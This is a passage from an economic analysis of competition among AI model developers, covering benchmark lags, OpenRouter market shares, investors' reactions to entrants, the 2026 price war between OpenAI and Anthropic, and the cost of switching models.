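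Unreleased models also make the lag harder to measure. Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached a given score with an internal model well before they released one. Entrants have unreleased models too, so the true lag is longer than the published one only if the leaders hold theirs back for longer. Customers can't buy unreleased models, but a leader with one ready can respond to an entrant very quickly. A few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models ready for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they do, the incumbent's response time in the hit-and-run formula is only days, and the threat of entry does little to hold down its price.

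Two models with similar overall scores may also be good at different things. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company buying a model for coding would have been better off with Fable, despite its lower overall score.

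In October 2026 Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, but on the tasks Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

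The tasks are few and come from a single employer, so another organisation might find a smaller difference or the opposite one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Similar differences appear in tests of freelance work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8's on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5's on 6.3 percent. Opus 4.8 succeeded about a third more often than GPT-5.5, although Artificial Analysis had rated Kimi K3 as comparable to both.

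Benchmark scores also leave out speed. Kimi K3 was near the top of the rankings at release but produced 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5. If established models with tied scores can differ this much in use, a customer learns little from an entrant's tied score without trying the model on their own work.

### Counting the entrants that matter

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, and the number of distinct models rose from 253 to 651. Entry looks easy by this measure, but nearly all the newcomers were in open-weight models. Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of closed models.

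Epoch AI's scores for spring 2026 show a similar divide. The table lists one leading model from each of seven developers.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Sold as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | Closed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | Closed |
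| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 | Closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | Open-weight |

Few firms have led the market in model capability since 2023. OpenAI led first, with GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models begins in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models and continues with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. xAI roughly matched OpenAI in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 147.4, compared with 147.3 for o3, which OpenAI had released that April. GPT-5 outscored both a month later. Anthropic took the record in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

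Other developers have become less prominent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases of each year. All four from 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Mistral doesn't appear again, and Meta's last Llama model on the list is from July 2024. All four releases from 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot. The list is one lecturer's selection, and Meta and Mistral are both still in business. Meta has returned to the leading group, but with a closed model.

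No firm has led without very rich backers. Google and Meta paid for their own models. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Anthropic. xAI started without a cloud company's backing, but it had Elon Musk's money and data from his social network, X. Alibaba owns shares in Moonshot. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, is the closest to an exception. Its R1 model was about level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, but 130 days behind on Raschka's general measure.

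Entrants have won a lot of business without reaching the top. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 62 percent a year later and 23 percent in July 2026. Those models' volume grew nearly fortyfold over the same period, so the entrants mostly captured new demand. Token counts overstate the entrants' revenue gains because open-weight models are usually much cheaper.

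### What investors made of DeepSeek and Kimi

Share prices offer another way to judge an entrant. A share in an established company is worth the profits investors expect the company to earn, discounted because they arrive later. If an entrant is likely to reduce those profits, the share price should fall as soon as investors realize this, long before it affects the company's accounts.

Taboga compared share price changes in the days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with those after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. For each company, he calculated the percentage change in closing price between the first and last days of a short window. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in either period, so for July 2026 he used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and based on the companies' expected share prices.

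| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | no data | −35.1% |

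The American stock market fell by the same amount after DeepSeek's R1 as after Kimi K3, but different companies took the largest losses. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing to train the model underlying R1, not counting earlier research. Investors inferred that developers might need far fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Kimi K3 cost customers roughly as much as other frontier models, so investors had no similar reason to expect lower demand for chips. It added a credible competitor at the existing price, and two other Chinese developers took the heaviest losses. Until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model.

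These figures are weaker evidence than a proper event study would give. Such a study subtracts the change that would have been expected anyway:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

*R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's, and *α* and *β* describe how the share usually moves with the market. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market (*β* = 2, *α* = 0), the market's 1.5 percent fall would account for 3 of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost. Taboga did not adjust for this. Nvidia is also a large part of the S&P 500, so adjusting for the market would remove some of the effect the adjustment was meant to isolate.

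The choice of dates is a bigger problem. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, but the window starts four days later, when prices began to move. A window chosen because prices fell in it is bound to show a fall. Both windows also coincided with company earnings reports, and the one in July 2026 overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused the changes.

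Even a clean estimate would be hard to translate into lost profits. Suppose investors require a return of 9 percent a year and expect a company's profits to grow by 5 percent a year forever. The company is worth 1 / (0.09 − 0.05), or 25 times its annual profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.2 percent, its value falls by 17 percent, to about 21 times its profit. So Nvidia's fall in market value could reflect a big drop in expected profits soon or a slightly lower growth rate for decades. Investors' forecasts may also be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

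The reactions bear on contestability because a new rival in a perfectly contestable market has no excess profit to take away. Z.ai's fall suggests investors had been counting on profits that depended on its lead among open-weight models. They seem to have worried much less about OpenAI and Anthropic, though few people trade those futures, so the prices may not mean much. The share prices of Alphabet, Microsoft and Alibaba are even harder to interpret because AI models are a small part of what these companies sell. If models made up a tenth of a company's value, losing a third of that would lower its share price by only about 3 percent.

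Soon after the launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual revenue. Paying that price makes sense for investors only if Moonshot can earn large profits for years, which it could not do if the next entrant could take its customers as easily as Moonshot hoped to take Z.ai's.

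## How fast customers change models

Customers on OpenRouter stop using a model version within months, but they leave its developer much more slowly. The slower rate matters more to an entrant, because customers who move to the same developer's next release bring the entrant no business.

### How quickly a version loses its place

Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model version on OpenRouter loses half its share of paid revenue within twelve weeks. They count from the version's fourth week because customers spend the first few weeks building it into their products. Over a full year, they estimate the loss at 96 percent, with a range of about 91 to 97 percent. The low end comes from versions that were still on sale after a year, which had done better than versions that developers withdrew early.

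OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the common pattern. It climbed to 18 percent of revenue, dropped in steps as rivals released new models, and had less than 1 percent a year after launch. OpenAI changed its price only once in that time. Developers keep selling versions long after most customers have left. When a developer announces that it will retire a version, typically eleven months after release, the version has about 2.5 percent of its peak share. Counting the models on sale therefore overstates how many are competing.

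A version can lose most of its share and still earn as much as before if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that was still on sale earned only 8 percent less at the end of the year than at the beginning. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large developers. If its revenue had grown at OpenAI's or Anthropic's rate, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

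Growth may not hide these losses for much longer. Kharazian (2026), an economist at Ramp, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 percent in October, or about 22 percent a year if that pace continues. In a market growing at that rate, a version that lost 96 percent of its share would lose 95 percent of its revenue.

### Who takes the lost share

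Comparing a version's share before and after a rival's release is a simple but unreliable way to find out who takes its customers, because releases come so often that customers are always still reacting to one. Zhang and colleagues found that a version's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one.

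They used an accounting method instead. It assumes that each version has an appeal, a number that covers everything attracting customers to it. A version's share is then its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale. In the invented example below, a rival releases a new version in the same week that version A's developer releases a successor to A.

| | Share before | Share after | Appeal before | Appeal after |
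|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 45% | 60 | 60 |
| Old versions | 40% | 30% | 40 | 40 |
| Rival's new version | not on sale | 20% | none | 26.7 |
| A's successor | not on sale | 5% | none | 6.7 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 133.3 |

Researchers see only the shares, so to work out the appeals they have to assume that some versions' appeal stays constant. Zhang and colleagues assumed this for versions that had been on sale for at least 26 weeks and had not changed price. In the example, the share of these old versions falls from 40 to 30 percent, so total appeal must have risen by a third, from 100 to 133.3. Version A has 45 percent of that, or 60, the same appeal as before. It lost share only because the total grew by 33.3. The rival's new version accounted for 26.7 of that growth, or 80 percent, and A's successor accounted for the rest.

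Zhang and colleagues broke down the share that 28 frontier versions lost in each week of their first year and added up the results. Newer versions from rivals accounted for 84 percent of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions for 14 percent. Price changes on older versions accounted for none of it.

The method assumes that new versions take customers from all existing ones in proportion to their shares. If people who use one Claude model tend to prefer another, the method will understate how many customers a developer's new versions take from its old ones. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the developer's successors accounted for about a third of the old version's loss and rivals for 79 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because the old version's appeal rose in this calculation, which offset part of the loss.

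The choice of old versions matters more. They may lose appeal for reasons of their own, such as having fewer hosts or running more slowly. Rivals took between 76 and 90 percent of the lost share when the minimum age was 12 to 45 weeks, but only 53 percent at 52 weeks, an age few versions had reached in the early data. The definition of a frontier version also matters. Rivals' share of the loss is about two thirds if the frontier is the top tenth of each week's new releases instead of the top tenth of all versions on sale. It is safer to conclude that rivals take most of the lost share than that they take four fifths.

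Zhang and colleagues found, using data on 277 applications, that older versions lost share entirely because applications replaced one version with another. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so the decline did not come from those applications losing business. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, but customers took about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment, partly because of switching costs.

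### Programmers move first

The speed of decline depends on what customers use the model for.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Science | 10% | 15 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |

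The theory behind the accounting predicts these differences:

yearly rate of decline = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* measures how strongly customers respond to capability, *s* is the version's share, and *g* is how much the capability of the models in use grows in a year. A version one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 21 times the share in programming, but less than twice the share in trivia. A coding tool fails when its model makes a mistake, so its makers have good reason to switch whenever a better model appears.

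On average across twelve uses, the predictions closely match the measured rates, even for versions released after the period that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate *θ*. The exception is translation, where a model is predicted to lose half its share in about 22 weeks but the data show no loss.

Slow adoption explains part of this. Customers keep taking up a new translation or role-play model for most of its first year, which hides the departure of others. Zhang and colleagues also measured the decline from each version's peak, and found that a role-play version loses half its share in about twelve weeks rather than seven months, while a translation version takes a little over a year. Starting from the peak exaggerates the decline, because a version's best week is partly luck. Role-play customers are probably less loyal than the table suggests, but translation customers do seem to stay.

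An entrant can win programming customers quickly if its model is good enough, but will lose them just as quickly. Translation customers are harder to win with a better model, though they may be worth more once an entrant has them.

### Loyalty to a developer

Suppose a developer has 20 percent of the market with one version, which loses half its share every twelve weeks. Every twelve weeks the developer releases a successor that starts with 10 percent and loses share at the same rate. A year later the original version has about 1 percent of the market, but the developer still has 20 percent. If its rivals do the same, each old version loses most of its customers to other companies, but no company's total share changes.

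Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, the revenue it gains shows no measurable decline within a year, because the developer's later models inherit that revenue. Rivals close much of the capability gap over the same period.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme case. It had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Fradkin examined this release using daily token counts from January to April 2025. Use of the older Sonnet fell as customers took up the new one, but use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek's models and Llama 3.1 did not visibly change, so Anthropic had mostly replaced its own product.

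Two Google releases from the same months, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a different effect. Customers took them up within weeks, but Fradkin saw no matching fall in the use of any other model and concluded that they had expanded the market. Demirer and colleagues later found the same for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, and confirmed that new Sonnet models mainly draw use away from older ones.

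Fradkin's findings could be consistent with rivals taking most of a version's lost share, because he tracked the number of tokens while OpenRouter's total rose from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion a day. A model that handled the same number of tokens throughout would have lost about 80 percent of its share with no drop on his charts. Gemini could have gained new customers, or new work from existing ones, that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Comparing usage before and after three releases can't show whether this happened, and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that customers first tried was free, with limits on use.

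Model developers can evidently keep customers without having the best or cheapest model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, but customers used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that benchmarks may miss some of Claude's quality, that customers may trust the brand, or that coding tools may work better with Claude.

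### The same few leaders

Rankings on OpenRouter changed often in 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each leading at some point. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models at the end of the year together had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and that none of them existed ten months earlier.

Turnover like this mainly shows that the existing firms are competing hard. It does not prove that the market is contestable, because the companies that took turns at the top had already paid the sunk costs of becoming frontier developers. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April 2025 to the end of the year. The leaders could have changed places just as often if a law had banned new developers during those months.

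Rivalry among three or four firms can still be good for customers, but it is more fragile than contestability. If one of four rivals runs out of money or merges with another, the remaining three have less reason to cut prices or release new models. In a perfectly contestable market, losing a firm would hardly matter, because an outsider could replace it. Even if no firm left, the leaders could compete less hard if each came to expect the others to match its price cuts.

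xAI is a partial exception, because it did enter from outside. It still led by one measure at the end of 2025. In the week of December 1, customers sent more tokens to its Grok 4.1 Fast than to any other model, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). That was 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12 percent.

Whether market share is measured by tokens or by spending matters even more for 2026. OpenRouter reports that open-weight models handled 31 percent of tokens in that December week and 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Recent entrants have replaced the established developers if share is measured by tokens. But nearly three quarters of spending still went to closed models, so the established firms kept most of the revenue that could pay for frontier training.

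On November 30, OpenRouter's customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Both companies had led OpenRouter's spending ranking in 2025. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) put Google at 51.5 percent of the two companies' combined total, up more than ten points in a week, after Google released Gemini 4 Neon. That jump shows how quickly OpenRouter's customers will try a new model.

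### Using several models at once

Multi-homing, or using more than one supplier, should make a market more contestable because customers can more easily move to a supplier they already use. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Microsoft Azure in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these multi-model firms still put over 90 percent of their use on a single model, so more than three quarters of all firms relied on one model for nearly everything. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms using several models were trying out alternatives and did not come to rely on them.

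The Azure figures count models, but multi-homing here means using several suppliers. A firm that runs a large and a small OpenAI model counts as using two, as does one that upgrades mid-month, so the figures would overstate multi-homing. They also leave out any models that Azure's customers use on other clouds, which would understate it. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Fradkin found more mixing of models within four popular applications. In two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Two chat applications, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, also used several models, with Shapes Inc favouring cheap, fast ones. But each application has many users, and each user may stick to one model.

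Ramp's payment records suggest that many firms now pay more than one supplier. In July 2026, nearly 44 percent of the businesses it tracks paid Anthropic and nearly 40 percent paid OpenAI, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the share that paid for any AI product at 55.9 percent in September. If these percentages cover the same group of businesses, and overall adoption was about the same in July, at least 28 percent paid both companies, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI.

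A payment to a supplier is weak evidence of how much a customer uses it. A firm that sends 5 percent of its work to a second supplier has shown that it can use that supplier, which may help it bargain with the first. But an entrant can't fund a training run if it gets only 5 percent of its customers' budgets.

### The price war of 2026

Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used Ramp's data to show how quickly Anthropic gained share among companies buying AI tools for the first time. In early December 2025, 60 percent of these companies' spending went to OpenAI and 40 percent to Anthropic. The split was even by early January, and by mid-March Anthropic was getting more than 73 percent. First-time buyers have no supplier to leave, so their choices can change faster than those of existing customers.

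That spring, demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was so strong that the company had frequent outages and ran short of computing power. Companies were also finding that their AI bills were rising and that most tasks didn't need the best model. In the summer, OpenAI set off a price war with three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differed in capability and some of which were cheaper to run. This account comes from 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

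The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies offered large customers discounts, but that Anthropic took a hard line once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave the more flexible OpenAI an opening. Suppose a customer pays $800,000 in advance for tokens with a list price of $1 million, and uses them all in nine months. If the seller then charges the list price, the next token costs 25 percent more than the last one, just when the customer has no commitment left and can take its next million dollars of work elsewhere.

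Reevo, a startup that sells AI software for sales teams, was one customer that left. Its chief executive, David Zhu, told the *Journal* that it was moving from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's to save money and depend less on a single developer. He said his preference might change again.

OpenRouter analysed spending by about 120,000 companies that used the two developers' models. Anthropic received three quarters of that spending at the beginning of the year and about half in September. If total spending had stayed the same, a quarter of it would have moved from Anthropic to the other developer in about eight months. Most of the companies were startups built around AI, and the rest included older technology firms and large companies. OpenRouter makes it easy for them to switch models.

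Other sources show a smaller shift, or none.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, from OpenRouter's data | Spending on the two developers by about 120,000 companies | Anthropic about 75%, OpenAI about 25% (start of 2026) | About 50% each (September 2026) |
| Сизов, from Ramp's data | US businesses that pay each developer | Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 39% (May 2026) | Anthropic nearly 44%, OpenAI nearly 40% (July 2026) |
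| Menlo Ventures | Companies' spending on API access | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% (2025) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% (2026) |

Kitson (2026) points out in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that analysts relied on payment records that summer because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publishing its accounts. Ramp's figures for July are too early to capture much of the price war. OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter, but Ramp wouldn't disclose how much those customers spent. A company that moves nearly all its work to OpenAI and keeps a single Claude subscription still counts as a customer of both, so the number of paying businesses will change later than spending does.

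The largest disagreement is with *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), which estimates that Anthropic's share of spending on the two developers rose from 60 to 64 percent over a year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution, but both estimates could be right. A year-over-year comparison would miss a rise in the spring followed by a partial fall in the summer. Large companies with contracts may also have been slower to switch than OpenRouter's startups.

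The effect of the price war is hard to isolate because several other things changed at the same time. GPT-5.6 brought new models as well as lower prices. Kharazian credited OpenAI's gains to the quality of Sol and said that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, had disappointed because of its price and data requirements. Anthropic had told Fable's users that it must keep their data for 30 days. Some users also complained about Fable's safety limits, and customers affected by the spring's outages had a reason to leave regardless of OpenAI's prices. Cheap Chinese open-weight models were also taking some of the simpler work from both companies.

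The demand estimates of Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much price alone could have done. When Anthropic's share fell from three quarters to half, spending on OpenAI relative to Anthropic tripled. A price cut wins more tokens, but each token then brings in less money, so

rise in ln(relative spending) = (*λ* − 1) × fall in ln(relative price)

where *λ* is again customers' readiness to move when relative prices change. If *λ* is 2, near the top of the estimated range, OpenAI's prices would have had to fall by two thirds relative to Anthropic's to triple its relative spending. If *λ* is 1.5, they would have had to fall by almost 90 percent. If *λ* is below one, as in the estimates from customers' behaviour, a price cut would have lowered OpenAI's share.

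A better model could have had the same effect much more easily. One standard deviation of capability raises the logarithm of relative share by 2.74, so tripling that share takes a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, or five months of progress at the frontier. These estimates are for single versions and may understate how much customers care about price. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's new models won it more business than its lower prices did, and that Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably helped OpenAI too.

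Incentives were also unusual in 2026 because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show investors a sustainable business (Hindustan Times, *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, 2026). A company in that position might accept low prices for a few months to show that it is gaining customers, then raise them once it has listed.

Prepaid contracts that ended at different times offer a better test. Some of Anthropic's customers used up their discounted tokens in the spring, before GPT-5.6 came out, and others did so in late summer. Both groups faced the same price increase, but only the second could move to the new models. If many customers in the first group also left, losing the discount was reason enough. If hardly any did, they were probably waiting for a better alternative. Anthropic could check this in its contract records.

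## Why changing models is costly

A business that buys a model through an API can send its requests to another developer's model by editing a line of code. Testing whether its product still works is the expensive part, and a large company's lawyers and security staff must also approve the new supplier. These switching costs let an incumbent charge more than a rival whose model is just as good.

### How one company replaced a retired model

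*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of model at Verint, which sells customer-support software. One of Verint's systems answers questions from call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire.

Verint considered only models that had already passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, which ruled out many candidates and left eleven. Its system also needs answers in a fixed format that other software can read. Verint dropped OpenAI's two open-weight models because they could not produce this format reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to its prompt.

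Testing took more work because the team also had to check its automatic graders. It tried five of them on answers to Verint's own customer-service questions. The best accepted 38 percent of the wrong answers, and the worst accepted 81 percent. Three people therefore graded a sample by hand, and the team used their grades to correct the automatic scores. Three candidate models failed because they were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and a fourth was too slow.

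The most accurate candidate was Claude 4.5 Haiku, from the same developer as the old model, but it was expensive, and Verint could not get it in three of the four regions it needed outside the United States. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files. Qwen3-32B was cheaper and faster than Claude 3 Haiku, and gave about 10 percentage points more correct answers on Verint's own questions and 6 points more on a public test.

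Rewriting the prompt, which people often expect to be a large part of the cost of switching, made little difference. The team tried five new prompts for Nova 2 Lite, two written by hand and three by software. None was clearly better on both tests, and one was worse on the public test. This was a single English-language trial on a simple task, so prompts may matter more elsewhere.

Verint's system only answers questions, and applications that do more need more new code when they change models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives medians for about 3,900 of these changes.

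| Type of application | Share of changes | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents before answering | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on the customer's own examples. That training does not carry over to a new model, so the customer has to repeat it. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 cases. In a smaller set that two people checked by hand, the three larger types needed 224 to 411 lines.

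Counting lines of code does not measure the work of testing, which many of these projects seem to have skipped. Only 4.5 percent of the programmers' notes on their changes mentioned a set of tests. A small developer can keep its switching costs low by skipping tests, if it accepts the risk of a worse product.

### What an incumbent can charge

A switching cost arises, as Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), whenever a customer makes an investment that is specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Suppose the investment costs *K*, and the customer buys *q* million tokens a month and expects to use the new model for *H* months. If the two models are equally good, the customer stays as long as the incumbent's price per million tokens is higher by less than

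*K* / (*q* × *H*)

The invented example below compares a large buyer, which uses 50 billion tokens a month, with a small one, which uses 500 million. The table shows how many days of staff work each needs to move to a rival's model and to the incumbent's next version. A day of staff work costs $1,000.

| Step | Large buyer, rival | Large buyer, next version | Small buyer, rival | Small buyer, next version |
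|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewriting prompts | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Re-running tests | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapting tools and agents | 50 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Security and legal approval | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $100,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Suppose a large buyer uses 50 billion tokens a month and would spend $200,000 to switch models, while a small buyer uses 500 million and would spend $8,000. If both expect to use the model for a year, the incumbent can charge the large buyer up to 33 cents more per million tokens than a rival does, and the small buyer up to $1.33 more, without giving either a financial reason to switch. If the incumbent charges $4 and the rival $3, the large buyer saves $50,000 a month by switching and recovers its switching cost in four months. The small buyer would save only $500 a month and need 16 months to recover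 its cost, so it stays.

When a provider retires a model, its customers have to pay for some of this work even if they stay. Casey and colleagues write that Verint faces a retirement roughly every 12 months, and that each one affects every product built on the model. When the incumbent retires its version, moving to the rival costs the large buyer only $100,000 more than moving to the incumbent's next version, and the small buyer $4,000 more. The large buyer recovers the extra cost in two months and the small buyer in eight, so both should switch to the rival.

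Kim found that only 8 percent of the changes that named a new model went to a different provider, while 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. Time pressure may be one reason so few switched. About 82 percent of projects made the change after the old model's shutdown date, and a programmer repairing a broken product will probably pick the nearest replacement. Of the projects that moved before the date, 13 percent changed provider, compared with 7 percent of those that moved after it, though Kim treats the two rates as the same. The provider's next version may also be good enough. For an application that needs six new lines of code, the possible savings may be too small to investigate.

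Larger customers seem to behave similarly. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and larger companies for Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23 percent had not changed models and 11 percent had changed supplier. Menlo was an investor in Anthropic, which was gaining customers at the time, so it had no obvious reason to understate switching.

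Customers do switch when the saving is big enough. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. That saving would cover even a $1 million switching cost within months.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how sellers, knowing that customers are hard to win back, compete for new ones with introductory offers in order to have power over them later. In the simplest theory, the early discount exactly offsets the later high prices. Klemperer says that most economic models instead predict higher profits for sellers, because customers who expect to stay care less about today's price. He also warns that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

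AI developers can in effect charge captive customers more than new ones without raising the price of a version on sale, because the price of equal capability falls by about 71 percent a year. After a year, a customer still using a version launched at $4 per million tokens pays about $2.84 more per million than the going rate for equal capability.

Switching costs don't always keep entrants out. A seller that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between profiting from its existing customers and attracting new ones. Klemperer notes that a seller with many captive customers will tend to keep its price high, which leaves room for an entrant that wants only customers who are new to the market. This opening suited AI developers while the market was growing several-fold a year. Once growth slows, an entrant has to take customers from other sellers, and Klemperer thinks switching costs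 obstruct this kind of entry most.

Switching costs are especially damaging to hit-and-run entry. If the incumbent matches the entrant's price after a month, the large buyer in the example has only one month of savings to cover its $200,000 switching cost. To win that buyer, the entrant would have to undercut the incumbent by $4 per million tokens instead of 33 cents. The incumbent can therefore keep its price $4 above cost even if the entrant has no sunk costs. Hosts of the same open-weight model mostly avoid this problem because a customer who moves between them keeps its prompts and most of its test results.

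### How long customers take to move

OpenRouter's customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual move to a new model. Zhang and colleagues assume that each version has a share it would settle at if everyone could move at once, and estimate that its share closes 12 percent of the remaining gap each week, measured in logarithms. After *t* weeks, 0.88^*t* of the gap remains. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the half-life is between four and eight weeks.

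Suppose a rival's release will eventually cut a version's share from 10 percent to 5 percent. The share is 9.2 percent after one week, about 7 percent after five and a half weeks, and 5.5 percent after sixteen. If 12 percent of an entrant's remaining future customers arrive each week, the entrant sells only about half as much in its first twelve weeks as it would if they all arrived on the first day. In the hit-and-run formula, that roughly doubles the margin an incumbent can safely charge.

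Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the work of checking and adapting to a new version. Some of the delay must also be the time customers take to hear about a release, so the half-life measures more than switching costs.

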